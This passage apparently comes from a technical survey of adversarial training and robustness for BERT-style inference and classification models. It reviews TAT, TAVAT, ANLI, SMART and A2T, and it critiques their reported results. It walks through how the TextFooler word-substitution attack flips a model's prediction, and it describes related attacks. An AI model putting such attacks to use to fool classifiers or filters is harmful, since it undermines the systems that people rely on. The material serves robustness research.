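| SNLI | 80.1 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| SciTail | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| MedNLI | 43.2 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 14.9 | 2.5 |
| HANS | 55.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 3.3 |

On SNLI and SciTail, all the adversarial methods help a little and score almost the same. TAT gets about 20 more answers right than VAT out of 9,800 on SNLI, and six more out of 2,100 on SciTail.

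These gains are also small compared with the benefit of training on the right data. Jiang and colleagues report that BERT-base scores 90.8% on SNLI's test set and 92.0% on SciTail's when trained on those datasets. TAT closes less than a tenth of the gap to that score on SNLI and about a tenth on SciTail. They also report that BERT-base reached 82.2% on SciTail's development set after training on only 235 SciTail examples. The development set seems to be a couple of points easier than the test set, but training on those 235 examples would probably still have given a higher test score than training on 392,702 MNLI examples with TAT.

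MedNLI shows by far the largest gain. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 43.2%, about ten points better than guessing among three labels, while all three adversarial methods scored between 56.8% and 60.6%. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and terms that MNLI lacks, and a model with steadier predictions may cope better with unfamiliar words. But the same methods gained only about one point on SNLI, so a gain of around fifteen points here is odd. An unusually poor baseline run would produce the same pattern, because every gain on MedNLI is measured against that one score.

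*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* found that models with nearly the same MNLI score can differ greatly in how well they generalise. Even on MNLI, its hundred models agreed less than their scores suggest. All of them were right on 66% of the development examples and all were wrong on 5%. On the remaining 29% or so, whether a model was right depended on the run.

TAT leads VAT on MedNLI by 2.5 points, or about 35 of the 1,400 test examples. This comparison doesn't depend on the ordinary baseline. With a test set of that size, sampling error alone is about 1.3 points for each score, and any variation between seeds would add to that, so the lead is suggestive at best.

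### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS to find out whether inference models understand how a sentence is built or merely notice that the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They tested for three shortcuts, each of which wrongly predicts entailment for pairs like these:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
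| All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which word overlap leads to the right answer and only 261 in which it leads to a wrong one. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly without using word order, by learning to predict contradiction whenever a negation disappears.

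Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments and half are not. The models choose among three labels, and McCoy and colleagues counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. A model that follows the shortcuts labels every pair as entailment and so scores 50%, as *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also notes. BERT came close to this, getting almost all entailment pairs right but mostly scoring below 10% on the rest. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

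Pereira and colleagues report only the overall HANS score, which could hide a trade between the two halves. The overall score does set a minimum for the non-entailment half. If the halves are equal in size and the model gets a share $a_E$ of the entailment pairs right, its accuracy on the others is

$$a_N = 2A - a_E \ge 2A - 100\%,$$

where $A$ is the overall accuracy. The minimum is 10.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 24.0% for FreeLB, 25.0% for VAT and 31.6% for TAT. If a model stays nearly perfect on entailment pairs, as the one tested by McCoy and colleagues did, its true figure will be close to the minimum, and TAT still falls for about two thirds of the traps. If TAT's accuracy on entailment pairs dropped to 90%, it would get 41.6% of the others right, and part of that gain would come from predicting entailment less readily.

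Small differences on HANS are hard to interpret because of how it was built. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. BERT tends to treat examples from the same template alike, so a model can gain or lose a whole template at once. Each template is worth 3.3 points of the overall score. TAT leads VAT by the same amount, so the lead could come from a single template. Pereira and colleagues list 3,000 HANS test examples rather than 30,000, which may be a typo or may mean they used a sample. In a balanced sample, each template would still be worth 3.3 points.

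TAT's error tally doesn't provide an obvious reason for the HANS result either. The model's most common error on MNLI is predicting neutral, so TAT mostly steers entailment and contradiction pairs towards that label. On HANS, the model instead predicts entailment too often. TAT could still help through MNLI's neutral pairs if the model mistakes them for entailment more often than for contradiction, because entailment would then be their more frequent target.

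SciTail offers a rough check on whether TAT reduced the model's reliance on shared words, since its premises and hypotheses also overlap heavily. TAT beats VAT there by only 0.3 points. This suggests that any improvement was narrow, but it doesn't rule out a real one, because SciTail's sentences are natural and may contain few of the constructions that HANS tests.

McCoy and colleagues reduced these mistakes more directly, by adding examples like those in HANS to the training data. Perturbing embeddings doesn't supply such counterexamples, because it leaves the word order and the label unchanged.

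### Fifteen languages

XNLI extends MNLI's development and test data to 15 languages. Professional translators turned the English pairs into 14 other languages, including Thai, Urdu and Swahili. For this test, Pereira and colleagues used the large version of XLM-R, a model pre-trained on text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on English inference data only and tested it on all 15 languages.

XLM-R averages 80.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 81.2% with R3F, 81.4% with R4F, and 81.7% with TAT. InfoXLM, which changes the pre-training instead, averages 81.4%. Pereira and colleagues claimed that TAT's average was the best result at the time.

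TAT improves on ordinary fine-tuning mainly outside the languages of western Europe. English gains 0.2 points, French gains 0.1 and German does not improve, while Thai gains 1.6, Hindi 1.5, Turkish 1.4 and Urdu 1.3. Pereira and colleagues conclude that TAT helps most with the languages least like English, although Swahili is an exception, gaining only 0.2. Swahili and Urdu account for more than half of TAT's lead over R4F, and R4F scores higher in English, French, German and Russian.

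The test set's 75,000 examples are less informative than 75,000 independent ones would be, because each language has the same 5,000 pairs in translation. A model that does well on some pairs in one language will often do well on them in several others. Pereira and colleagues also didn't run VAT or FreeLB on XNLI. R3F and R4F use random noise, so comparing TAT with them doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. TAT's lead could come from the adversarial direction of the perturbations, the choice of target, or differences in tuning. The result does show that adversarial fine-tuning in English can accompany better transfer to other languages.

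### What changed inside the model

Pereira and colleagues offer several analyses of why TAT works, but most compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of targeting from the effect of VAT's smoothness penalty.

The TAT paper tabulates the model's errors on MNLI by gold label and predicted label, and reports that TAT reduced errors "across the board". That is good for accuracy, but it isn't particularly what we would expect from the method. If the error tally matters, TAT should remove more of the frequent errors than VAT does, with less of an advantage on the rare ones. The same table for VAT would have tested this directly.

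They also grouped the development examples by how the five annotators had voted, from unanimous to three votes for one label and one for each of the others. TAT beat ordinary fine-tuning in every group, with larger gains on the ambiguous examples, especially in genres missing from the training data. Jiang and colleagues had found much the same pattern for SMART, which does not use targets. Models also tend to make more errors on ambiguous pairs, which leaves more room for improvement. When annotators split three to two, matching the majority more often is only weak evidence of better understanding.

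Another pair of plots shows how the training loss on MNLI changes as the parameters move away from their final values. The surface is wider and flatter after TAT. Researchers often associate flat surfaces with better performance on new data, because a slight mismatch between training and test data then reduces accuracy less. The plots are limited evidence, though, because they cover only two directions in a space with 110 million dimensions and show the effect of changing the parameters, whereas TAT trains against changes to the input.

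Only the oracle experiment examines the targeting itself. In it, a fixed tally of errors worked about as well as the running one, but Pereira and colleagues give no scores. They also report no run with a uniform tally, so the experiment can't show that targets need to be chosen based on the model's errors. They list other ways of choosing the target as future work.

The appendix describes only the datasets and doesn't supply the missing seeds or controls. The paper also doesn't report accuracy under attack. Its closest test is HANS, whose sentences were difficult for BERT but are fixed in advance and don't adapt to the model. The paper cites a well-known study of word substitution attacks on classification and inference models, which would have provided a ready-made test.

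## Aiming at weak words and weak examples: token-aware training and Adversarial NLI

TAT tallies which pairs of labels a model confuses, but this gives it no choice of target label on most GLUE tasks, which have only two labels. Two other approaches look for weakness in particular words or examples. Li and Qiu (2020) introduced token-aware virtual adversarial training (TAVAT), which keeps a separate record for every word piece in the vocabulary. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write examples that the current model gets wrong.

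### A stored perturbation for every word piece

FreeLB draws a new random perturbation for each batch and bounds its size over the whole text. Li and Qiu object to both choices. The word "not" means much the same across sentences, so a change to its embedding that misled the model once may do so again. A single bound for the whole text doesn't distinguish words that matter to the task from words that don't.

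TAVAT therefore keeps a table with one row for each word piece, the same shape as the model's table of embeddings. The program adds two perturbations to each input. One is FreeLB's $\delta$, which starts from random noise. The other, $\eta$, starts from the stored rows for the word pieces in the text. In each of K search steps, the program updates row $i$ of $\eta$ by

$$\eta^i \leftarrow n^i\left(\eta^i+\alpha\,\frac{g^i}{\lVert g^i\rVert}\right),\qquad n^i=\frac{\lVert\eta^i\rVert}{\max_j\lVert\eta^j\rVert},$$

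where $g^i$ is the gradient of the loss for that row and $n^i$ uses the lengths before the step. It then projects $\eta$ as a whole back into the bound $\epsilon$. After the last step it writes the rows back to the table, where they wait for the next text that contains the same word pieces. Everything else follows FreeLB, including training on the gold label. Li and Qiu call the method "virtual" because its perturbed embeddings correspond to no real text, but unlike the VAT of Miyato and colleagues it can't use unlabelled data.

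Suppose three word pieces have stored perturbations of length 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the step size is 0.03, and each gradient points along the stored row. The step lengthens the rows to 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The scaling then multiplies them by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, leaving 0.07, 0.025 and 0.01, so the gap between the longest row and the others widens. When every gradient points along its stored row, a row grows only if it is less than one step size shorter than the longest row in the text. If the second gradient had pointed the opposite way, that row would have shrunk to 0.005.

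Li and Qiu say the scaling gives larger bounds to word pieces with larger gradients, but the printed rule doesn't quite do this. It divides each gradient by its own length, so a word piece with a large gradient moves as far as one with a small gradient. A word piece's row grows when its gradient keeps pointing the same way from one text to the next, which can happen even if the word piece has little effect on the answer.

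Li and Qiu took $\epsilon$, the step size and K from FreeLB to keep the comparison fair. But the program bounds $\delta$ and $\eta$ separately, so their sum can be up to twice as long as the longest perturbation FreeLB allows.

### What TAVAT gained

These are development scores for BERT-base. The last column repeats TAT's scores from Pereira and colleagues.

| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | TAVAT | TAT |
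|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 72.6 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| MRPC | 84.1 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| CoLA | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| STS-B | 89.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 90.8 |

TAVAT beats FreeLB on every task, by 4.0 points on RTE (a difference of 11 examples) and 3.1 on CoLA, but only 0.4 on MNLI. It also beats TAT on RTE and CoLA, which have two labels, and loses to it on MNLI, which has three. This pattern would be consistent with each method helping where it has something to target, but TAT also leads on QQP, MRPC and STS-B, and the two papers used different training set-ups.

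The ordinary scores are again identical to those Jiang and colleagues published, although Li and Qiu describe them as coming from their own re-implementation. Li and Qiu's FreeLB runs also seem to omit the reuse of dropout masks, even though much of FreeLB's gain on small tasks depended on it. Part of TAVAT's lead may therefore come from a weakened FreeLB baseline.

TAVAT's lead mostly disappears on GLUE's hidden test set, where Li and Qiu compare it with the FreeLB scores that Zhu and colleagues had submitted. TAVAT is ahead on RTE (71.0% against 70.1%), CoLA and SST-2, but behind on matched MNLI (85.2% against 85.7%) and STS-B. The abstract reports a rise in the GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but the table of test scores doesn't support this. The averages over the table's eight tasks are 80.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for TAVAT. The 78.3 appears to include a low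 score on WNLI, which the table leaves out.

With ALBERT-xxlarge, a stronger model than BERT-base, TAVAT beat FreeLB's published development scores on seven of eight tasks, by at most one point. It added only 0.2 and 0.4 points of F1 to ordinary fine-tuning on two datasets for finding the names of people and places, even though a record of individual word pieces might be expected to help most when the model has to label every word. Li and colleagues found TAVAT about as accurate as FreeLB under word substitution attacks.

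### Is it really about weak words?

Li and Qiu removed the stored perturbations and the scaling in turn:

| Stored perturbations | Scaling | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 74.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 |
| no | yes | 73.0 | 87.5 | 60.3 |
| yes | no | 72.5 | 87.0 | 59.5 |
| no | no | 70.0 | 86.0 | 57.5 |

On RTE, scaling alone achieves 3.0 of the 4.0 points and storage alone 2.5, so the two overlap. The last row's RTE and MRPC scores are identical to FreeLB's, and its CoLA score is identical to the one Li and Qiu report for free training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues. If Li and Qiu copied these scores from the baselines, the last row has no second perturbation, and some of the gain in the other rows could come simply from perturbing the input more.

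Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that TAVAT finds weak *words*. The table also has rows for BERT's special markers, such as the one that opens each text. When Li and Qiu limited the table to these markers, BERT scored 73.5 on RTE, 87.0 on MRPC and 61.0 on CoLA. With only the other 30,000 or so rows, it scored 73.0, 86.5 and 60.6. The few marker rows thus did slightly better than all the word rows together. BERT's prediction depends on the opening marker, so a perturbation stored there may affect how the model processes the whole text.

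Li and Qiu also added the finished table to BERT's embeddings before ordinary fine-tuning. With the table learned on RTE, the RTE score rose from 63.5% to 72.0%. A table learned on CoLA, the grammar task, still raised it to 70.0%. Li and Qiu conclude that the table contains some universal information that improves the embeddings. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the idea that the table records where a model is weak on a particular task. They ran no control with random rows of the same size, and the low baseline inflates both gains.

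### Paying people to fool the model

Nie and colleagues gave crowd workers a short passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. When the model erred, the worker explained why they thought it had. Two other people then checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. If the checkers still couldn't confirm a label, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. These checks address the problem of wrong labels, which is a serious one for word substitutions.

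Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a dataset collected in rounds. After each round, researchers trained a new model on everything collected so far and had people attack that one.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT-large | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | the same, FEVER and round 1 | the same and round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
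| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors confirmed by checkers | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to premises and hypotheses. In rounds 2 and 3, the program switched randomly between several copies of RoBERTa so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

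The checking mattered because about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3 failed it. Nie and colleagues also found that confirmed errors were much more useful for training than the same number of unchecked examples. In later rounds, training on the unchecked examples left accuracy at chance. Yet most of the ANLI training set is unchecked, because it includes the attempts that the model answered correctly. The error rates in the table imply around 16,000 confirmed errors. The development and test sets use 6,400 of them, which leaves about 10,000 for training, or 6% of the training set.

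### What earlier rounds did for later ones

These are test accuracies for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large as Nie and colleagues added each round of training data. They also trained all the RoBERTa models on FEVER. Random guessing would score 33%.

| ANLI training data | BERT round 1 | BERT round 2 | BERT round 3 | RoBERTa round 1 | RoBERTa round 2 | RoBERTa round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
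| round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that training on more rounds makes models more robust. For RoBERTa, though, training on earlier rounds did not help with later ones. Training on rounds 1 and 2 left its round 3 score at 20.4%, two points lower than without them, and only round 3's own training data raised it. This comparison is biased against RoBERTa, because people wrote the round 3 test to fool that model. The test is fairer to BERT, which people tried to fool only in round 1. BERT's round 3 score rose from 28.8% to 33.4% with two earlier rounds, which is about the level of guessing, and to 46.1% with the third.

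The workers' success rate is a more direct measure, and the closest this work comes to an attack success rate with human attackers. Rounds 2 and 3 both attacked RoBERTa and included Wikipedia passages. On those passages, confirmed errors fell from 8.1% of attempts in round 2 to 6.9% in round 3, and the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. This suggests that the extra training made RoBERTa somewhat harder to fool with new attacks, although the workers may instead have run out of ideas.

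Clean accuracy changed little when the models were trained on all three rounds. RoBERTa's matched MNLI score rose from 90.6% to 91.0%, while BERT's fell from 86.7% to 85.6%. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with ANLI, keeping the amount of training data fixed, RoBERTa's development accuracy on round 3 rose from 27.1% to 42.0%. Its accuracy rose by half a point on matched MNLI and fell by 0.2 points on SNLI.

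### What the writers found

An expert labelled 500 development examples per round by the kind of inference they needed. Over half in every round depended on outside knowledge or additional facts. In round 1, 38% involved numbers, such as working out an age from two dates. That share fell to 10% in round 3, probably in part because other sources contain fewer dates than Wikipedia. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later coded all three development sets in finer detail to find which inferences were hardest for models.

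One writer was given a passage about the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and wrote that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. RoBERTa predicted contradiction, but the checkers agreed with the writer that the correct label was entailment. No search over embeddings would produce such a sentence. But the label was correct only in 2019, when the sentence was written, so a model that labels the pair correctly today should be scored as wrong.

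Other labels depend on how one reads a word. In one example, a passage about a survey says a man gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says he gave some of it. The gold label is contradiction, since "some" usually suggests "not all". In formal logic, "some" doesn't rule out "all", so the label would be entailment, which RoBERTa predicted. The checkers agreed with the writers' labels about as often as in SNLI and MNLI, between 84% and 86% of the time, so ANLI isn't unusually noisy in this respect.

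Training on ANLI mainly improved RoBERTa on the weaknesses that the people writing ANLI's examples had targeted. Nie and colleagues tested the model on artificial "stress tests", after tuning it on each test's development data. Adding ANLI to the training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms by four to five points. They write that ANLI also seemed particularly useful for negation and word overlap, but in their table RoBERTa's accuracy barely changed on negation and fell slightly on word overlap, from 67.9% to 67.4% on the matched half.

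Human writers also have habits that a model can learn. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the model that was also given the passages. They argue that the tests are so hard that having the passage barely helps. The small gap could equally mean that much of RoBERTa's gain from ANLI came from learning how people phrase false statements.

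Part of the ANLI test set comes from workers who wrote none of the training data, so it can be used to check whether a model has learned the training writers' style. Before any ANLI training, RoBERTa scored slightly higher on these workers' examples than on the whole test set (33.7% against 32.8%). After training on all three rounds, it scored lower on them (49.7% against 53.7%). Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but one would expect a deficit that appears only after training if the model had partly learned that style.

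### SMART on ANLI

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with SMART on the combined training data of ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, and compared its scores with those Nie and colleagues reported for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test set | Ordinary | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.9 | 49.8 |
| Round 3 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| All | 53.7 | 57.1 |

SMART gains 3.4 points overall, almost entirely in round 3, and loses 1.4 in round 1. The paper's text claims a gain of 7.4 points on the test set, but that figure comes from subtracting 49.7%, RoBERTa's score on the examples by workers who contributed only to the test set. The same mix-up probably explains the low baseline in ALUM's comparison.

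Even 3.4 points may overstate SMART's lead over RoBERTa. The three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 test examples, and weighting RoBERTa's round scores by these sizes gives an overall accuracy of 55.0%, not the reported 53.7%. The same calculation reproduces every other overall score that Nie and colleagues report for models trained on ANLI and its companion datasets. If the round scores are right, SMART's lead is 2.1 points.

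When Jiang and colleagues trained on ANLI alone, SMART scored 56.9% against 51.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART scored almost as well as it did with the other datasets included, which fits the idea that the smoothness penalty partly makes up for missing data. However, the gain in round 3 could instead come from how the examples were selected. The writers chose examples that fooled RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning, so a model trained by any other method might avoid some of those errors. XLNet, a different model, scored 48.3% on round 3 with ordinary fine-tuning.

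### Larger models

Early large language models did poorly on ANLI when given only a few worked examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance on round 3, and that the largest, with 175 billion parameters, closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result at the time. On round 2, GPT-3 scored between 33.9% and 35.4%. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 36.6% to 39.7% on the same round for a model three times as large. Both models scored well below RoBERTa-large, which has 356 million parameters but was trained on ANLI.

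By November 2024 that had changed. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on the round 3 development set. With a few examples in the prompt, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, though none exceeded 70%. SMART had scored 47.6% on the same data. These were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they are now two years old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. Madaan and colleagues note that among the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's reported a score on a language inference benchmark. This practice has left few published scores for models from 2025 and 2026.

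### A tally, a table and a writer

| | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| TAT's error tally | 6 counts on MNLI | almost nothing beyond the adversarial step |
| TAVAT's table | about 23 million numbers for BERT-base | memory, but no more passes than FreeLB |
| ANLI | 162,865 training examples | roughly 1,300 hours of writing, plus the checking |

The hours are calculated from the mean time per confirmed error and the estimated 16,000 errors. That human work can target weaknesses in how a model handles word order, which the less laborious methods, the tally and TAVAT, can't represent. For example, a model wrongly decides that the HANS premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The tally would count this error with thousands of unrelated cases of non-entailment mistaken for entailment. TAVAT would start from its rows for "doctor",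 "paid" and the other words, and it would use the same rows if the premise were "The actor was paid by the doctor", which does entail the hypothesis. A person who suspects such a weakness can write both pairs and label them.

But the person has to think of it first, and the workers on ANLI evidently preferred dates. Their examples also stay fixed while the model changes. The tally is updated for the current model without extra work, whereas ANLI's last round targets a RoBERTa model from 2019. For this reason, Nie and colleagues intended people to keep collecting new rounds, but they left a detailed cost comparison with ordinary data collection to future work.

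## Training on word substitutions and testing against other substitutions

The people who wrote ANLI's examples took several minutes to find each confirmed model error. A program that swaps words for near-synonyms can find one in seconds, and researchers can rerun it whenever the model changes. They use such programs to produce training examples and to measure accuracy under attack.

### How TextFooler finds a substitution

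*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word substitution attack that many later studies use as a standard test. The attack needs only the probability the model gives each label for the texts submitted to it, not access to the model's parameters or gradients.

Take the premise "The museum closed its east wing in March for repairs" and the hypothesis "Part of the museum was shut in March", and suppose that a model gives entailment a probability of 0.90. With invented numbers, an attack could go like this:

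1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word of the hypothesis in turn and records how far the probability of entailment falls. It falls to 0.55 without "shut", to 0.70 without "part" and to 0.82 without "March". The program ignores words such as "the" and "of", and begins with "shut".
2. **Propose synonyms.** It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech, such as "closed" and "sealed".
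3. **Check the meaning.** It puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original, using a network that turns whole sentences into vectors. It discards candidates that change the sentence too much.
4. **Query the model.** "Closed" leaves entailment at 0.88 and "sealed" lowers it to 0.52. Neither changes the answer, so the program keeps "sealed" and moves on to "part".
5. **Stop when the answer flips.** With "portion" in place of "part", entailment falls to 0.41 and the model predicts neutral. If several candidates flip the answer, the program picks the one that stays closest to the original sentence. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

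The result is "Portion of the museum was sealed in March". A careful reader might also hesitate to call that an entailment, since a museum can close a wing without sealing it.

The program never goes back on a substitution, which saves it from an impossible search. A text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes each has

$$(M+1)^N-1$$

altered versions. The MNLI texts that Jin and colleagues attacked had 11 words on average, so 50 substitutes per word would give about $6\times10^{18}$ versions. TextFooler needed an average of 78 queries.

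These few queries were enough to reduce BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI from 85.1% to 9.6%, with changes to 15% of the words, or fewer than two per text. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Much of this drop came from using the ranking to choose which words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still scored 59.2% on SNLI.

Some of these successes probably aren't errors by the model. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 SNLI pairs before and after the attack, and the labels agreed 85% of the time. If all the disagreement came from changed meanings, about 13 of the 85 points that BERT lost on SNLI would not count as mistakes. In one of their examples, the premise says that a kid is running, and the attack changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". That swap would be harmless in a film review,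 but here it changes the correct label from entailment to neutral.

### Other sources of substitutes

Attacks differ mainly in where they find substitutes. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to predict replacements, as BERT was pre-trained to do. These replacements fit the sentence better than TextFooler's synonyms but may not mean the same thing as the original word. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". BAE therefore also filters candidates by sentence similarity and part of speech.

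People judged BAE's replacements to be more natural than TextFooler's. On three review datasets, their sentiment labels matched the recorded ones for 90–96% of the original texts, 84–85% of those with BAE's replacements and 79–83% of those with TextFooler's. With replacement alone, BAE was a weaker attack on BERT than TextFooler on six of seven datasets, but it became stronger when it could also insert words.

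*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also takes its substitutes from BERT's guesses. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and bases its substitutions on both how important a word is and how much a synonym changes the prediction. PSO (particle swarm optimisation) uses another lexical database, HowNet, and searches over combinations of substitutions rather than choosing them one at a time.

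### A2T: an attack cheap enough for training

Jin and colleagues also used TextFooler to generate training data. They took altered SNLI training examples that had fooled BERT, added them to the training set and retrained BERT from scratch. Accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) reports a similar experiment with PWWS on film reviews, in which accuracy under attack rose from 26.3% to 29.3% for one older network and fell from 13.5% to 10.5% for another. In both experiments, the altered texts targeted the model as it was before retraining, so the retrained model could have new weaknesses that no training example covered.

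*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* introduces A2T ("attacking to training"), which makes new examples for the current model before each adversarial epoch. That requires a faster attack. TextFooler runs the model once for every word it ranks, whereas A2T gets the whole ranking from one forward and one backward pass. The importance of word $i$ is

$$I(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L\rVert_1,$$

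the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss over all the numbers in the word's embedding $e_i$. A2T takes its synonyms from the same word vectors as TextFooler. It checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler, and the faster ranking accounts for about three quarters of the saving.

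Training starts with one ordinary epoch, followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, the program attacks the current model until it has altered versions of 20% of the training set. It then trains the model on the originals and the altered texts, using the gold label for both and weighting the two losses equally. On IMDB, attacking a larger share of the data did not make the model more resistant.

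A2T training works well against A2T's own attack. On SNLI, the attack succeeded on 53.3% of attempts against an ordinary BERT and on 15.6% after A2T training, a relative reduction of 70.7%. Assuming the attack was run only on inputs that the model had classified correctly, accuracy under attack rose from roughly 42% to 76%.

### Old examples and new attacks

The paper measures resistance to other attacks in two ways, which suggest very different levels of robustness. The success rates in the table below come from new attacks on 1,000 test texts. The "old examples" columns give the A2T-trained model's accuracy on texts that had already fooled the ordinary BERT.

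| Attack | SNLI success, ordinary | SNLI success, A2T-trained | SNLI old examples | IMDB success, ordinary | IMDB success, A2T-trained | IMDB old examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 53.3 | 15.6 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 12.7 | 94.6 |
| TextFooler | 97.5 | 92.2 | 42.0 | 85.0 | 66.0 | 94.0 |
| BAE | 76.7 | 75.9 | 42.7 | 60.5 | 46.7 | 78.4 |
| PWWS | 98.5 | 97.5 | 39.8 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 89.1 |
| PSO | 92.1 | 89.1 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 16.5 | 87.0 |

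On SNLI, the trained model gets 42.0% of the old TextFooler examples right, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeds 92.2% of the time. By the same rough conversion as before, accuracy under TextFooler rises from about 2% to 7%, close to the gain Jin and colleagues got with their simpler method. The difference for BAE is small enough to be due to chance.

The ordinary model scores 0% on the old examples because the sample contains only examples it got wrong. Almost any other model would score higher. TextFooler also stops at the first substitution that flips the answer, so many of its examples probably lie just past the ordinary model's decision boundary. Retraining moves the boundary slightly, which puts some of them back on the right side. SMART's gain on the last round of ANLI may have a similar cause.

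Jin and colleagues tested two older networks, neither with any defence, on examples that TextFooler had used to fool BERT. The networks got 84.1% and 85.1% of the IMDB examples right, and 58.2% and 54.6% of the SNLI ones. After A2T training, BERT scored 94.0% on IMDB examples that had previously fooled it, higher than the older networks, but only 42.0% on SNLI, lower than both. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different examples and an older network shares fewer of BERT's weaknesses than a retrained BERT does. A second ordinary BERT with a different random seed would have been a better control, but the A2T paper doesn't include one.

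The old examples show that the trained model avoids some of the ordinary model's mistakes. This would matter if an attacker prepared texts on one model and used them against another. But the old examples are weak evidence of how well the trained model resists an attacker who can query it. The success rates are the relevant figures for that case.

The attack success rates on IMDB are more encouraging. A2T training reduced PSO's success from 43.8% to 16.5% and lowered the other three attacks' success by 14 to 19 points. One possible reason is that film reviews are longer and usually express their sentiment many times, whereas the answer to an SNLI pair can depend on a single word. Some of the gain may also come from more varied training data. Adding reviews machine-translated into German and back, without using any attack, reduced the A2T attack's success from 42.9% to 33.1%.

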